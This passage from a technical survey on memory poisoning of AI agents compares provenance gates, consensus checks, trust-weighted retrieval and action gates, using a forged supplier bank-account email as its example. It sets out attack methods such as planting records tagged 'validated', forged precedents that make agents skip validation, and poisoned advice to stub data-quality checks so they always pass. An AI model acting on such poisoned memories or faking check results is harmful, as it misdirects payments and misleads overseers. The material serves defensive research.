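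Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, showed how to infer copying from the data alone. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so independent sources will often agree on the true answer but rarely on the same false one. Shared false answers therefore suggest copying.

Let ε be the chance that a source gets an answer wrong by itself, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the chance that a copier copies any given answer. Each answer that two sources both give changes the odds that one copies the other by a factor:

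- Both give the same true answer: (1 − ε + cε) / (1 − ε)
- Both give the same false answer: (cn + ε − cε) / ε
- They give different answers: 1 − c

With the values that Dong and colleagues used for a set of bookstore listings (ε = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8), each shared true value multiplies the odds of copying by 1.2, each shared error by about 400, and each disagreement by 0.2. One shared error is therefore as strong a sign of copying as about 33 shared true values.

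This is circular, because recognising shared errors requires knowing the true answers, and a vote can't establish those without knowing which sources copy. Dong and colleagues solve this by estimating which sources copy, discounting those votes, picking the winning answers, and repeating until the answers settle. They have to allow for copying from the first round, because otherwise a much-copied source could win the first vote and its errors would then be mistaken for shared truths.

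They illustrate the method with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Two of the sources copy a third, with a few changes, and a plain majority vote gets three researchers wrong. For one researcher, the copied source and its two copies name one employer, while the other two sources name Google. After the method discounts votes for copying, the three votes total about 1.25 and the two for Google total 1.85, so Google wins. The method gets four researchers right, and all five once it also gives more weight to accurate sources.

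One study compared author lists from 877 online bookstores and checked the results for 100 books against their covers. Choosing the most common list was right for 71% of the books. Discounting copied lists raised this to 83%, and also weighting bookstores by their accuracy raised it to 87%. Voting among only the ten most-copied bookstores was right for 58%, so being widely copied was not a sign of accuracy.

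Dong and colleagues also simulated deliberate falsifiers who all gave the same wrong answer to one question, against 25 ordinary sources. When the falsifiers copied one another on everything else, even 1,000 of them failed to get the wrong answer accepted. When they copied only half of their other answers and chose the rest at random, six were enough. Four were enough when the source they copied was right about everything else and each falsifier varied a fifth of its answers. The method is therefore poor at catching a small group that deliberately varies its answers, though it catches wholesale copying well.

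The bookstores offered more than 24,000 listings to compare, but an accounts agent may have only one account number from each source, so it would have trouble inferring links between sources this way. It's better off recording those links as they arise.

### Echoes in agent memory

An agent can also create false agreement without an attacker. *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory* (2026) describes a shopping agent that keeps saving new versions of an old recommendation for keto bars. When the user later asks for low-carb frozen vegetables, these copies crowd out the correction and redirect the choice. The paper defines memory echo as the extra exposure that a claim and its descendants gain in retrieval without independent evidence. Its remedy starts from a rule close to He and Yu's, that a paraphrase of a retrieved memory inherits that memory's source. Several records can therefore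 amount to one piece of evidence.

Echoes can pass between agents too. Hongwei Xu (2026), in *Mesh Memory Protocol*, specifies a format in which every message carries the identifiers of all the messages it descends from. An agent that receives a claim compares those ancestors with the identifiers of its own past messages:

ancestors(incoming claim) ∩ own messages ≠ ∅

If a claim's ancestors include any of the receiving agent's own messages, the claim at least partly repeats what that agent said earlier. If they don't, the claim may be independent support, but the test can't confirm this. For example, two agents may both be relaying a third agent's claim, and the receiver would find none of its own messages among the ancestors of either.

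The evidence for the protocol comes from deployment reports, not a benchmark. Louck points out that the protocol has no proven resistance to Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many to pass a rule that counts parties. In the main deployment, three agents with different roles ran the same Claude model. Agents that share a model might misread separate documents in the same way, and a record of ancestors wouldn't show this shared error.

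*When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026) describes GovMem, a system that decides whether a claim reported by several agents should enter long-term memory. GovMem looks for a wider range of links between reports. It groups those that share a prompt, a tool, some context or a parent event, and counts each group as one piece of support. It then checks for contrary evidence and stores the claim, rejects it or sends it to a person.

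The GovMem paper compares GovMem with simpler rules on synthetic cases and on 120 human-labelled candidate memories from the project's own records. "Wrongly stored" is the share of automatically stored memories that should not have been stored.

| Rule | Synthetic: wrongly stored | Synthetic: recall | Project records: wrongly stored | Project records: recall | Project records: sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
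| Count the reports | 60% | 100% | 44% | 100% | 0% |
| Count distinct sources | 63% | 50% | 40% | 99% | 0% |
| Group linked reports (GovMem) | 4% | 96% | 3% | 45% | 69% |
| Send all linked reports to a person | n/a | n/a | 3% | 88% | 49% |

On the synthetic cases, counting distinct sources did no better than counting reports, and it lost half of the good memories. This is probably because it rejected true claims that agents had copied and accepted false ones from sources that looked separate but shared a prompt or some other link. A corroboration requirement that counts names or web addresses could fail in the same way.

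GovMem's advantage is less clear on the project records. It made few mistakes mainly because it sent most candidates to a person. A simple rule that sends every linked report to a person was just as accurate and stored far more good memories without human review. On the 35 candidates that Qi and colleagues held back for testing, 11% of the memories GovMem stored were wrong, with a 95% interval from 0% to 38%.

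People find independence hard to judge as well. In a further test on 133 candidate memories from coding agents, two reviewers agreed in only 56% of cases on how the supporting evidence was linked. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, was 0.40, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

### TMA-NM's two-source rule

Louck's TMA-NM mostly avoids judging independence case by case. The operator decides in advance which principals to trust, a principal being a party or system with its own identity, such as a company register or a bank's confirmation service. When the agent proposes a consequential action, the gate works as follows:

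1. Find v, the value that matters for security, such as the account to pay.
2. Collect the untrusted memories that point to v. If there are none, allow the action.
3. Collect the independent trusted principals that support v. If there are at least two, mark the untrusted memories as corroborated and allow the action.
4. If the user has given a fresh approval for this exact action, use up the approval and allow the action.
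5. Otherwise, refuse.

The supplier's email doesn't count as one of the two required confirmations, and neither do further emails that agree with it. On the day of the change, the company's ledger can't confirm account X because it still lists the old account. If a clerk updates the ledger from the email, the ledger supports account X but shares an upstream source with the email. A genuine notice therefore needs two outside confirmations or an approval. Louck leaves open how often two such confirmations exist in practice.

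The approval in step 4 is a single-use token tied to the tool, the value, the amount, a one-time number and the time. If anyone changes the payee after the employee approves, the token no longer matches and the gate refuses the payment. The token proves that she approved this payment, but she may have done so only because the agent showed her the number from the email.

For step 3, two principals are independent only if they have distinct cryptographic identities, belong to separate administrative domains and share no upstream data source. An internal register and a bank's confirmation service would qualify, but two services from the same vendor would not. The software records each principal's domain and rejects pairs from the same domain. It can't detect on its own when two companies buy their data from the same provider, and Louck names such hidden dependencies as a remaining risk.

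The software keeps both the labels and the count of supporters outside the memory store, so merging or splitting notes doesn't change the count.

Louck tested each part of the design by removing one at a time, across eight models. Without origin labels, attacks succeeded as often as with no defence. Attacks still never succeeded when the corroboration rule was removed, but the share of legitimate tasks completed fell from 96% to 77%. The labels therefore provide the security, and corroboration lets some true outside information through. A gate that always refused untrusted values would be even safer but much less useful.

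Louck's third theorem states that this combination is sufficient. In the formal model, a gate is non-malleable if it fixes authority by origin and raises it only through k independent trusted principals or a fresh approval for the action. Such a gate also never lets an untrusted memory authorise a consequential action without that corroboration or approval. TLC confirmed this in all 3,270 reachable states of the small model used for the first two theorems.

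To extend the result to larger systems, Louck shows that no single step can turn a safe state into an unsafe one:

- Writing a memory only fills an empty slot, so it can't affect an action already taken.
- Paraphrasing changes only the text and the links of descent, which the gate doesn't read.
- Raising a memory's authority already requires k independent trusted principals.
- Acting requires the gate's conditions to hold.

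TLC checked these steps in the small model, and Louck argues by hand that the number of memories and sessions makes no difference. The last two points hold almost by definition, since the gate enforces the same condition that defines safety in the theorem. The proof is still useful because it rules out ways around the gate. But it assumes the principals are independent, and most of the practical difficulty lies in that assumption.

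Step 2 also leaves a gap, because the two-source rule applies only when an untrusted memory points to the value. If an attacker takes over the company register and changes the supplier's account there, no untrusted memory is involved, and the gate allows the payment with only one source. Louck argues that requiring two principals limits the damage from a single compromised channel, but in the current algorithm this holds only for values that also come from an untrusted memory. A stricter version would require two sources for every new payee, and therefore more confirmations.

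Louck traces the two-source rule to separation of duty, a principle that Clark and Wilson set out for commercial computer systems in 1987. For example, one clerk prepares a payment voucher, a supervisor approves it and a different clerk issues the cheque, so that no one can commit the fraud alone. Under TMA-NM, an attacker must likewise compromise more than one party to get an untrusted value corroborated. But separation of duty divides the power to act without ensuring that there is separate evidence for a fact, which corroboration requires. If the first clerk filled in the voucher from the fraudster's email, and the supervisor and second clerk check only the voucher, all three are relying on the same source.

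## Corroboration by outcomes

When a claim has few independent sources, an agent can use results as evidence instead. It acts on a memory and gives that memory more influence if the result is good. It can also check the memory against what it remembers of similar tasks. Neither method needs a second party to vouch for the claim, so both would be useful for a note like the supplier's new account number.

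### When a result is evidence

A result supports a memory only if the agent observes it through a channel the attacker doesn't control and the result would probably have been different if the memory had been false. To protect the action itself, the result also has to arrive before the harm is done.

Bayes' rule quantifies the second condition, as it did for agreeing sources. If a remembered command works 95% of the time when the memory is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, one success multiplies the odds that the memory is right by 0.95 / 0.05 = 19. But a bank that doesn't check the account holder's name will accept a payment to any valid account, so one accepted payment, or ten, multiplies the odds that the remembered account is the right one by about 1.

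Stronger evidence may come later. If an unpaid supplier complains within a month 95% of the time, a month without a complaint makes the odds that the supplier was paid about 20 times higher. That is good evidence for the second payment, but it arrives after the first has been sent.

| Memory | Result the agent sees | Different if the memory is false? | Outside the attacker's control? | Before the harm? |
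|---|---|---|---|---|
| This command restarts the server | The server restarts, or an error appears | Yes | Yes | Usually |
| The supplier uses account X | The bank accepts the payment | No | Yes | No |
| The supplier uses account X | The supplier complains, or doesn't | Yes | Usually | No |
| Brand A makes the best printers | The order goes through | No | Yes | No |
| This data needs no validation | The job reports success | No | Not if the memory tells the agent to report success | No |

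Corroboration by outcomes works best for technical procedures, where a mistake usually causes a visible failure. A biased recommendation may never cause one. If an agent recommends a printer and it works, nobody learns that another would have been better.

Agents may also settle for a weak result when a stronger one is available. *Experience Rot* (2026) tested six models on tasks where their earlier experience was out of date. After writing something, an agent could accept the tool's acknowledgement or read back what the tool had stored. Agents that had done the earlier task themselves read back in 30% of runs and succeeded in 46%. Agents given a hand-written history that included a read-back copied the step in 84% of runs and succeeded in 88%. The read-back doesn't explain the whole gap, because agents given a hand-written history without it read back less often (17%) but succeeded more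 often (58%) than agents with their own experience.

Even a reliable result reflects the whole task, and one memory is only a small part of that. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) looked at how agents used individual memories in tasks with an automatic pass-or-fail score. Of 383 runs in which a memory helped, 89 still failed, and of 16 runs in which a memory did harm, 5 still passed. In 71 runs, an agent with memory solved a task that all four baseline runs had failed, but a memory had visibly helped in only 6 of those 71 runs. A system that credits every retrieved memory when a task succeeds would mostly be crediting memories for successes they did not cause.

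### Agreement with remembered experience

A-MemGuard doesn't wait for a result. It compares a memory with the agent's other experience before the agent acts. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *A-MemGuard*, describe the process as follows:

1. The agent retrieves several memories related to the request, four by default.
2. For each memory, the language model explains how that memory bears on the request.
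3. The system reduces each explanation to a reasoning path, a chain of things and the relations between them.
4. It scores how far each path diverges from the group and drops any memory whose score exceeds a threshold.
5. It saves the rejected paths as "lessons". If the agent's next plan resembles one, the agent has to reconsider.

For example, the memory "always prioritize urgent-looking emails" seems reasonable by itself. When a phishing email arrives, that memory favours opening it, while memories of handling other emails favour a different action, so the system drops the first memory.

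Wei and colleagues tested this against AgentPoison, an attack that plants records that the agent retrieves when a request contains a trigger. They used a health records agent and a question-answering agent, each with two language models and two search methods (DPR and REALM). The attack figures below are for the whole task, and the last column gives the health records agent's accuracy without an attack.

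| Model and search method | Attack success, health records | Attack success, questions | Accuracy without attack, health records |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, DPR | 100% → 36% | 36% → 23% | 83% → 71% |
| Llama 8B, DPR | 100% → 36% | 48% → 43% | 63% → 64% |
| GPT-4o-mini, REALM | 100% → 13% | 28% → 18% | 77% → 75% |
| Llama 8B, REALM | 100% → 6% | 54% → 34% | 49% → 39% |

The paper's main claim is that the defence cuts attack success by over 95%. That holds at the retrieval stage for the health records agent, where success fell from 100% to about 2% or less. Success over the whole task, the measure that matters to a patient, fell by 64 to 94 percentage points. For the question-answering agent, the drop was 5 to 19 points. Against an attack through ordinary queries, average success fell from about 67% to 26% on one model and from 66% to 23% on the other.

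The defence depends on legitimate memories outnumbering poisoned ones in each search. When Wei and colleagues raised the number of retrieved memories from two to eight, the attack success rate on the health records agent fell from 42% to 4%, and accuracy on ordinary tasks rose from 47% to 66%. They assume that only a small fraction of stored memories are poisoned, so a larger sample is more likely to contain a clear majority of legitimate ones.

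Facts are harder to check this way than procedures. A health records agent has many examples of how to answer a similar query, but an accounts agent may have only one note about a supplier's bank account. *MemForm* (2026), a benchmark of memory poisoning, adapted A-MemGuard to skip the check when there is only one record, because a single record has no consensus to diverge from.

Older notes about the supplier can't distinguish a forged notice from an honest one, because both contradict them. Past results make this worse, because every earlier payment to the old account went well. A-MemGuard would probably drop both notices or keep both, since they produce the same reasoning path, "supplier, has account, X". In a separate set of agent scenarios, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning from malicious and harmless memories shared less than 1% of its structure, but that may hold only for harmful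 advice.

### Usefulness without provenance

A memory system can also score each memory by how much it seems to help. Wu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Forget to Improve*, built such a system, CURATOR, for agents that run on small devices and share memories with one another. It decides what to keep, send and accept by giving each memory m a score:

ρ(m) = (V(m) − λH(m)) / b(m)

Here V is the memory's estimated value, H its estimated harm, λ the weight placed on harm and b the memory's size in bytes.

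V depends partly on whether the memory makes the agent's answers more consistent across several samples. Measuring this requires no feedback from the world, but it fails the second condition for evidence. A false note that makes the agent name account X in all ten samples also makes its answers perfectly consistent.

H includes a provenance term based on where the memory came from, how often it has been reinforced across sessions and how much it reads like an injected instruction. Wu and colleagues planted between two and fifteen poisoned memories and measured attack success on three small models, with five runs per setting. About 80% of attacks succeeded without the provenance term, which was no better than keeping every memory, and none succeeded with it. Attackers write poisoned memories to look useful, so a score based on usefulness alone gives no basis for removing them.

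The term did not noticeably reduce task accuracy in these tests. Accuracy was 0.605 with it and 0.604 without it, but results varied by about 0.1 between runs, enough to hide a loss of several points.

Wu and colleagues then let the attacker forge the origin, so that planted memories appeared to be the agent's own. Attack success rose gradually with the number of planted memories and reached 30% at fifteen. The gate still stopped most attacks because it also checks the wording. But CURATOR accepts honest memories from other agents, despite their outside origin, partly because they don't read like instructions. A plainly worded false account number might pass for the same reason.

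### Forged successes

If an agent gives memories more influence because they record past success, an attacker can fabricate those records. In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) hid fabricated experiences in a documentation file for a data-analysis agent. When the agent read the file and ran the code in it, the code built a memory store with 100 ordinary records and 10 harmful ones, all written as past solutions. The harmful records were tagged "validated" and "safe". Over 12 ordinary requests, they made up 23 of the 48 records the agent retrieved (48%), although they were 9% of the store.

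Srivastava and He measured retrieval and did not count harmful actions. Harmful actions would probably be less frequent than retrievals, since the agents in Dash and colleagues' benchmark usually didn't follow the fabricated successes they had stored.

Several of the harmful records also falsify the evidence of their outcomes. One is an instruction to fill missing values with zero and mark the job as successful. Another replaces the data-quality checks with a function that always returns "true". An agent that follows this advice will see every check pass, and a system that learns from outcomes will treat that as evidence that the record is sound. The result has to come from something the agent can't change, such as a test suite it has no access to.

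Srivastava and He propose that the agent cryptographically sign an experience only after the environment confirms that the task succeeded, and ignore unsigned experiences. They have not tested this defence. It should keep out experiences copied from a document, because the attacker has no signing key. It would not help if the agent followed a bad procedure and passed a weak check, because the agent would then sign the new record itself.

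In *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) forged a record of reasoning instead. Their attack, FARMA, plants three entries in a health records agent's memory stating that another part of the system has already validated a batch of patient data. Ten more entries then cite the earlier ones as precedent and quote a growing number of "prior runs". When a real import request arrives, the agent finds what look like its own notes and skips validation.

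The forged entries are now the majority, so A-MemGuard's consensus favours the attacker. Each figure below comes from 50 trials. An attack counted as a success only if the agent behaved safely with an empty memory and did what the attacker wanted with a poisoned one.

| Agent (GPT-4o-mini) | No defence | A-MemGuard | SENTINEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Question answering | 52% | 46% | 6% |
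| Shopping | 48% | 38% | 0% |

Karamchandani and colleagues got the same health records results with two other models. They attribute the lower rates on the other agents to competing evidence. When it decided, the question-answering agent had two retrieved passages, and the shopping agent had three product listings. The health records agent had no other evidence to compare with its memory.

SENTINEL, the researchers' own defence, looks mainly for signs of forgery in the text, such as stock phrases and implausible claims of perfect success. It rejected none of 326 honest entries. However, the researchers took its list of suspicious phrases from FARMA's templates, and in a preliminary test SENTINEL gave no significant protection against an attacker who knew the patterns and paraphrased to avoid them.

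FARMA assumes a strong attacker who can write to the memory store and label the entries as the agent's own verified work. An outsider who can only send emails couldn't forge those labels if the platform sets them, as in Xu and colleagues' firewall. The platform could also check a claim such as "Validation complete" against a log of tool calls that the agent can't edit, which would show whether the validation happened.

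The agent can also create a false precedent without any forgery. Suppose it pays the fraudster and saves the note "Paid the supplier's invoice to account X; payment successful". The note is accurate except that it implies the account belongs to the supplier. A month later, the agent retrieves this note together with the original one, and account X now has a payment history. Wei and colleagues studied this kind of loop in undefended agents under the query-based attack and found that the attacker's success at planting records rose steadily with each round.

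Louck's TMA-NM would break the loop, because the payment note would inherit the low authority of the email it came from. A system that lets good outcomes raise a memory's authority could restart the loop if it counts results such as a bank accepting a payment.

### Memories on probation

A more careful approach is to treat each new memory as provisional until results confirm it. Hao, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Remembering Is Not Enough*, do this in DiscernMem, a system for teams of agents. To judge a memory m on a task q, DiscernMem runs the task twice from the same starting point, once with only that memory and once with none, and compares the scores:

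Δ(q) = s(q; m) − s(q; no memory)

This largely avoids crediting a memory for a success that had another cause. DiscernMem also tests each new memory on similar earlier tasks, excluding the one that produced it, so a memory can't pass just by fitting the task it came from. DiscernMem activates a memory if the differences are consistently positive, and can retire it if it causes sustained harm or a repair fails.

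Hao and colleagues tested DiscernMem on question answering, programming and planning, using a small language model in three multi-agent systems. Average scores rose from 42–46 without memory to 57–60 with DiscernMem, slightly above the best competing method in two systems and about four points above it in the third. *MemGuard* (2026), a different system from A-MemGuard, stores a verifier's score with each memory and uses it to decide which memories to retrieve and which to retire. It scored 2 to 8 points higher than the best earlier memory method on coding and web tasks. Both evaluations measured task performance, not resistance to poisoning.

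DiscernMem's probation has a large security gap because agents can retrieve provisional memories and act on them. A safer version would let a provisional memory inform an answer but not a consequential action. True memories would then be unavailable for such actions until confirmed, and some might never be confirmed. In one of the question-answering tests, between 37% and 60% of stored memories never reached an agent, so a system that relied on real use for confirmation would never have confirmed them. Replaying earlier tasks helps, but Hao and colleagues note that pass-or-fail scores still slow promotion because most comparisons show no difference.

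Replays also require tasks that the system can repeat and score automatically, which rules out irreversible actions. An agent can't pay a real invoice twice to compare the results, and a simulated bank would accept payment to either the correct account or an attacker's.

The nearest equivalent for a payment is to send a small sum to the new account and ask the supplier, on a phone number already on file, whether it arrived. The attacker does not control the answer, which would probably be different if the account were false, and only the small sum is at risk. But the supplier could confirm the account number in the same call, without a test payment.

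## Preferring trusted memories or requiring them

Until someone confirms the supplier's new account, the agent has a note with a low-trust label, and its designers have to decide what that label changes. They can use it in four ways:

| Use of provenance | Rule | Effect on the note from the supplier's email |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking bonus | Trust adds points to a memory's search score | It appears if its wording matches the request closely enough |
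| Cap | Untrusted memories may fill only a set share of the context | It competes with other untrusted notes for a few places |
| Threshold | The system stores or retrieves only memories above a trust level | The agent never sees it |
| Action gate | Any memory may inform an answer, but only an authorised one may cause an action | The agent can mention the new account but can't pay it |

### How much a trust bonus can offset

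Aegis, the memory layer that Karunanidhi attacked with plain false statements, uses a ranking bonus. For a query q, it gives each memory m the score

score(m) = wₛ · sim(q, m) + wₜ · trust(m) + other terms

Here sim measures how close the memory is to the query in meaning, with 1 as the closest match, and wₛ and wₜ are weights. The origin label sets the trust value: 0 for untrusted, 0.5 for unknown, 0.7 for internal (which includes the user's own conversations), 0.85 for privileged and 1 for system. The other terms cover the memory's age, track record and metadata, and are treated as equal here.

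A trusted memory a ranks above an untrusted memory b when

wₛ · sim(q, a) + wₜ · trust(a) > wₛ · sim(q, b) + wₜ · trust(b)

Rearranging gives

sim(q, b) − sim(q, a) < wₜ · (trust(a) − trust(b)) / wₛ

The right-hand side is the margin, the largest similarity advantage that the bonus can offset. The trust gap between internal and untrusted memories is 0.7. Aegis shipped with wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15, so its margin was 0.15 × 0.7 / 0.60 = 0.175. Because of their borrowed wording, the false records were 0.32 more similar to the query than the genuine evidence was, so the bonus was too small to offset this advantage. Karunanidhi then tried a "corrected" setting of wₛ = 0.45 and wₜ = 0.35, which raises the margin to 0.544.

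Even the larger margin depends on the false record having a definite origin label. If the system has lost track of the record's origin and labels it unknown, the trust gap shrinks to 0.2 and the corrected margin to 0.156. A false record with a similarity advantage of 0.32 would then outrank the trusted one again.

### Results at two weights

Karunanidhi ran each setting on the same 120 questions. The 360 false records had the untrusted label, and all other records had the internal label. For each question, the model read the fifteen highest-scoring records.

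| Setting | Accuracy | Share of context that was false | Questions with a false record ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Attack, no bonus | 0.300 | 20% | 100% |
| Attack, shipped weights | 0.317 | 20% | 87% |
| Attack, corrected weights | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

At the shipped weights, the agent answered 38 questions correctly instead of 36, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.80). The bonus moved a genuine record into first place for 13% of questions, but the fifteen records given to the model for each question still included all three false ones (20%).

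The corrected weights improved accuracy (p = 0.0015) but recovered only about a third of what had been lost. With these weights, a false record almost never ranked first, but an average of 1.3 false records per question still reached the context, where they can evidently mislead the model even from a lower rank.

### When untrusted memories are harmless or necessary

Every untrusted record in these tests was false, so the label alone was almost enough to determine the answer. Karunanidhi therefore built two more sets of memories for the same 120 questions.

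In Corpus M, a random fifth of the records that contained no evidence also got the untrusted label, so about 94% of untrusted records were harmless. With the false records present, the corrected weights still raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700. But the agent didn't need any of the harmless untrusted records, so pushing them out of the results removed distractions along with the false records. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.700 as an upper limit on the benefit.

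Corpus N contained no false records, but the records that held the answers were labelled untrusted. Accuracy fell from 0.858 (103 correct answers) without a bonus to 0.042 (5 correct answers) with the corrected weights, because the search did not return any of the records that held the answer for any question.

In 96% of its answers, the agent admitted that it didn't know. The failure would be harder to notice in the supplier case, because the old account is still on file under a trusted label. The agent would probably give that account with no sign that anything had changed.

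Few companies will receive all their useful information through untrusted channels. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional, so if 10% of the evidence arrives through untrusted channels, the agent will fail to answer about 10% of the questions it otherwise could. Nobody has measured how much evidence arrives this way in a real deployment. An attacker could also exploit the rule without planting anything false, by getting genuine information delivered through an untrusted channel, which would push it far down the ranking.

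### Why no weight works

Karunanidhi concludes that this kind of bonus has no usable setting, because a weight large enough to resist the attack also excludes all untrusted information. The experiments covered only two settings, so the conclusion about the others is based on arithmetic.

At the corrected weights, an untrusted record starts 0.35 × 0.7 = 0.245 points behind an internal one, and similarity can contribute at most 0.45 points. An untrusted record therefore cannot outrank an internal record with a similarity above about 0.46, because it would need a similarity above 1. Each question came with roughly 250 records of conversation, and Karunanidhi considers it practically certain that at least one internal record in such a set is that similar.

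That argument is slightly too strong, because a record doesn't have to rank first. It only has to beat the weakest of the trusted records that would otherwise fill the fifteen places, which is how some false records still got in. But a comparison with that weakest record leads to much the same conclusion. Let f be its similarity to the query and e the similarity of honest evidence. If the honest evidence is untrusted, it enters the context when

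e − f > margin

A false record that is 0.32 closer to the query enters when

e + 0.32 − f > margin

The false record always has the larger lead. Any margin that keeps it out of the context therefore keeps out honest untrusted evidence too.

The bonus might still rank false records below trusted evidence, even if it lets them into the context, while also admitting honest untrusted evidence when nothing better exists. This needs a margin above 0.32 but below e − f. Karunanidhi argues that similarities in the corpus vary by about as much as the attacker can gain, which would leave little or no room between those limits. No test used a weight in that range.

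The conclusion applies to scores that add trust to similarity, not to caps, thresholds or action gates. It also depends on the similarities in this experiment, which came from one embedding model (the component that turns text into numbers for comparison) and one collection of chat histories. An embedding model that separated relevant from irrelevant records more widely could leave a usable range.

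Designers can also keep the bonus for trusted sources small and rely mainly on agreement between sources. *MIRAGE* (2026) does this in a system that writes long answers from web pages. A claim with n independent supporters scores log(1 + n), and the trust rating of its source adds between 0.10 and 0.45. The first supporter adds 0.69 points, the second 0.41 and the third 0.29, while the best-rated sites get 0.35 more than the worst. Before a small adjustment for search rank, a claim with two supporters and the lowest trust rating scores 1.20, and one with a single supporter and the highest rating scores 1.14. This lets little-known sources influence the answer, but it's a poor rule for bank account details, because two obscure websites shouldn't outrank the company's own register.

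### A cap on untrusted context

Karunanidhi proposes a cap on how much of the context untrusted records may occupy, instead of a bonus. Untrusted records could not exceed the cap however similar they were to the query, but there would still be room for some useful ones. Karunanidhi has not built or tested this.

Based on the measurements, the cap would probably have to be very low. Without a defence, the false records filled three of the fifteen places, so a cap of 20% would have changed nothing. A cap of one record would still admit the false record that best matched the question, and one is enough to supply a wrong account number. In Corpus N, the records containing the answer filled about half of the context without a defence. A cap of one would drop most of them, which is still better than losing them all.

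Honest and false untrusted records would also compete for the same few places. If those places go to the records most similar to the query, the attacker has the advantage again, because a forged notice written to match "Which account do we pay?" could displace the supplier's genuine but rambling email.

### Thresholds depend on the score behind them

With a trust threshold, high similarity can't make up for low trust, because the system excludes every memory below the threshold. The defence then depends on how the system calculates trust.

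*SuperLocalMemory* (2026) gives a trust score to each agent that writes memories. Every agent starts at 1.0, and the system stops it from writing or deleting once its score falls below 0.3. Flagged content lowers an agent's score by 0.03, and each further signal has slightly less effect, so the system would block an agent only after about 27 flagged writes in a row. One false note can be enough to redirect a payment, and the system may never flag a note that reads like ordinary business.

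The threshold in Wu and colleagues' CURATOR did much better when poisoned memories passed from one agent to another. Attack success was 62–64% without the provenance term and 3% with it. The provenance term also covers wording, though, so the result doesn't show that a threshold on origin alone would do as well.

Sunil and colleagues tested thresholds on the health records agent they had attacked by redirecting one patient's data to another. Their defence gives each candidate memory a trust score from 0 to 1. A guard model judges whether the agent's code is safe and relevant and whether its answer is right. Further checks can run the code again and look for phrases such as "refer patient X to patient Y". The agent stores only memories whose scores meet a threshold, which it applies again at retrieval after lowering the scores of older memories.

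They ran 101 malicious queries against the defended agent with each of two models:

| Model | Candidate memories | Rejected | Stored | Malicious among those stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 23 (scores of 0.4 or less) | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 151 | 69 (scores of 0.4 or less) | 82 (all scored 1.0) | 54 |

With GPT-4o-mini, the memory contained no malicious entries because the agent stored nothing. The run is weak evidence of how well the threshold recognises attacks, since only 2 of the 101 malicious queries reached it. With Gemini, about two-thirds of what the agent stored was malicious, all with the highest possible score. No score in either run fell between 0.4 and 1.0, so moving the threshold within that range would have made no difference.

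This is evidence against trust scores that a model derives from content, not against thresholds on origin labels. It agrees with the poor results that Louck got from scoring memories for malice. An origin label alone wouldn't have solved the problem, because the attacker was an ordinary user of a shared agent and most designs give users' words high trust. The label would also have to record whose affairs each user may speak for.

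Lowering trust with age can also favour forged memories over genuine ones. If a supplier's correct account number was stored three years ago and a forged replacement was stored last week, the correct number loses trust first.

### What an action gate gains and leaves open

Action gates such as Xu and colleagues' firewall and Louck's TMA-NM don't rely on the search to exclude false memories. So an employee who asks about the supplier can learn that an email announced a new account and can phone to check, which the ranking in Corpus N made impossible.

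The protection also holds when the agent works through several steps. Louck tested agents that could look up information, read the result and then pay or send something. They fetched the poisoned value and acted on it in 62% of 128 episodes without a defence, and never with TMA-NM. The check took about 1.3 microseconds, while a language model took about two seconds to judge a memory.

However, the gate controls only the agent's own actions. Suppose an employee asks which account the supplier uses, the agent answers "account X", and she makes the payment herself on the bank's website. That payment does not pass through the gate. Louck reports that biased answers remained common under every defence in the study, including TMA-NM. An action gate would not have changed Karunanidhi's results either, because that benchmark consists entirely of questions.

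*SAFE-Mem* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2026) measured how many attacks this still lets through. It used 2,999 attack cases from Dash and colleagues' MPBench and counted an attack as successful if the agent's answer endorsed the false memory or acted on it. Recall here is the share of users' explicit requests to remember something for which the agent could later answer from memory. The figures are for GPT-4o-mini.

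| Defence | Attack success | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49.8% | 79.5% |
| MemLineage (gates sensitive actions) | 45.4% | 81.1% |
| TMA-NM, checking only security-relevant values | 39.4% | n/a |
| TMA-NM, withholding all memories derived from outside content | 2.4% | 9.6% |
| SAFE-Mem | 6.2% | 85.9% |

The 39.4% comes from the version closer to Louck's description, which allows untrusted memories in answers. It shows how much influence false memories can still have under an action gate, but it doesn't mean TMA-NM fails at its intended purpose. Withholding every memory with an outside source removes nearly all of that influence, but also most of the memory's value.

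SAFE-Mem takes a middle course by deciding separately for each use of a memory. It sorts claims into five kinds, according to how much of the agent's conduct they would control:

Description < Attribute < Preference < Rule < Permission

The channel sets the highest level of claim that a source can establish. An outside email can establish only a description, which is a report of what the sender wrote, even if the sender claims to grant a permission. When a request comes in, a language model decides which level of claim the request needs, and the system withholds memories below that level. The system could therefore use the supplier's email to answer "What did the supplier write to us?" but not "Which account do we pay?"

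This closes much of the gap but creates a problem for honest suppliers. An employee who asks only the second question would get the old account and might never learn that a notice had arrived.

SAFE-Mem's high recall probably comes partly from how it organises memories, which differs from the other systems in the table. But the security gain comes from the rule about uses. With the same organisation but without that rule, attacks succeeded 62.3% of the time. The attack figures may be somewhat too high. Li and colleagues checked 200 of the automatic verdicts by hand and disagreed with 33, 27 of which had counted a harmless answer as a successful attack.

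A simpler remedy is to show the model every memory with a label stating how far to trust it. Li and colleagues tried this for requests where no memory qualified, which made up 21% of attack requests on GPT-4o-mini and 31% on the newer GPT-5.6-terra. Compared with withholding the memories, labelling them raised attack success from 6.2% to 19.6% on the older model and from 2.6% to 6.2% on the newer one. This implies the older model followed the labelled falsehood in roughly two-thirds of those cases and the newer one in about an eighth. Labels worked better on the stronger model, but withholding the memory was safer on both.

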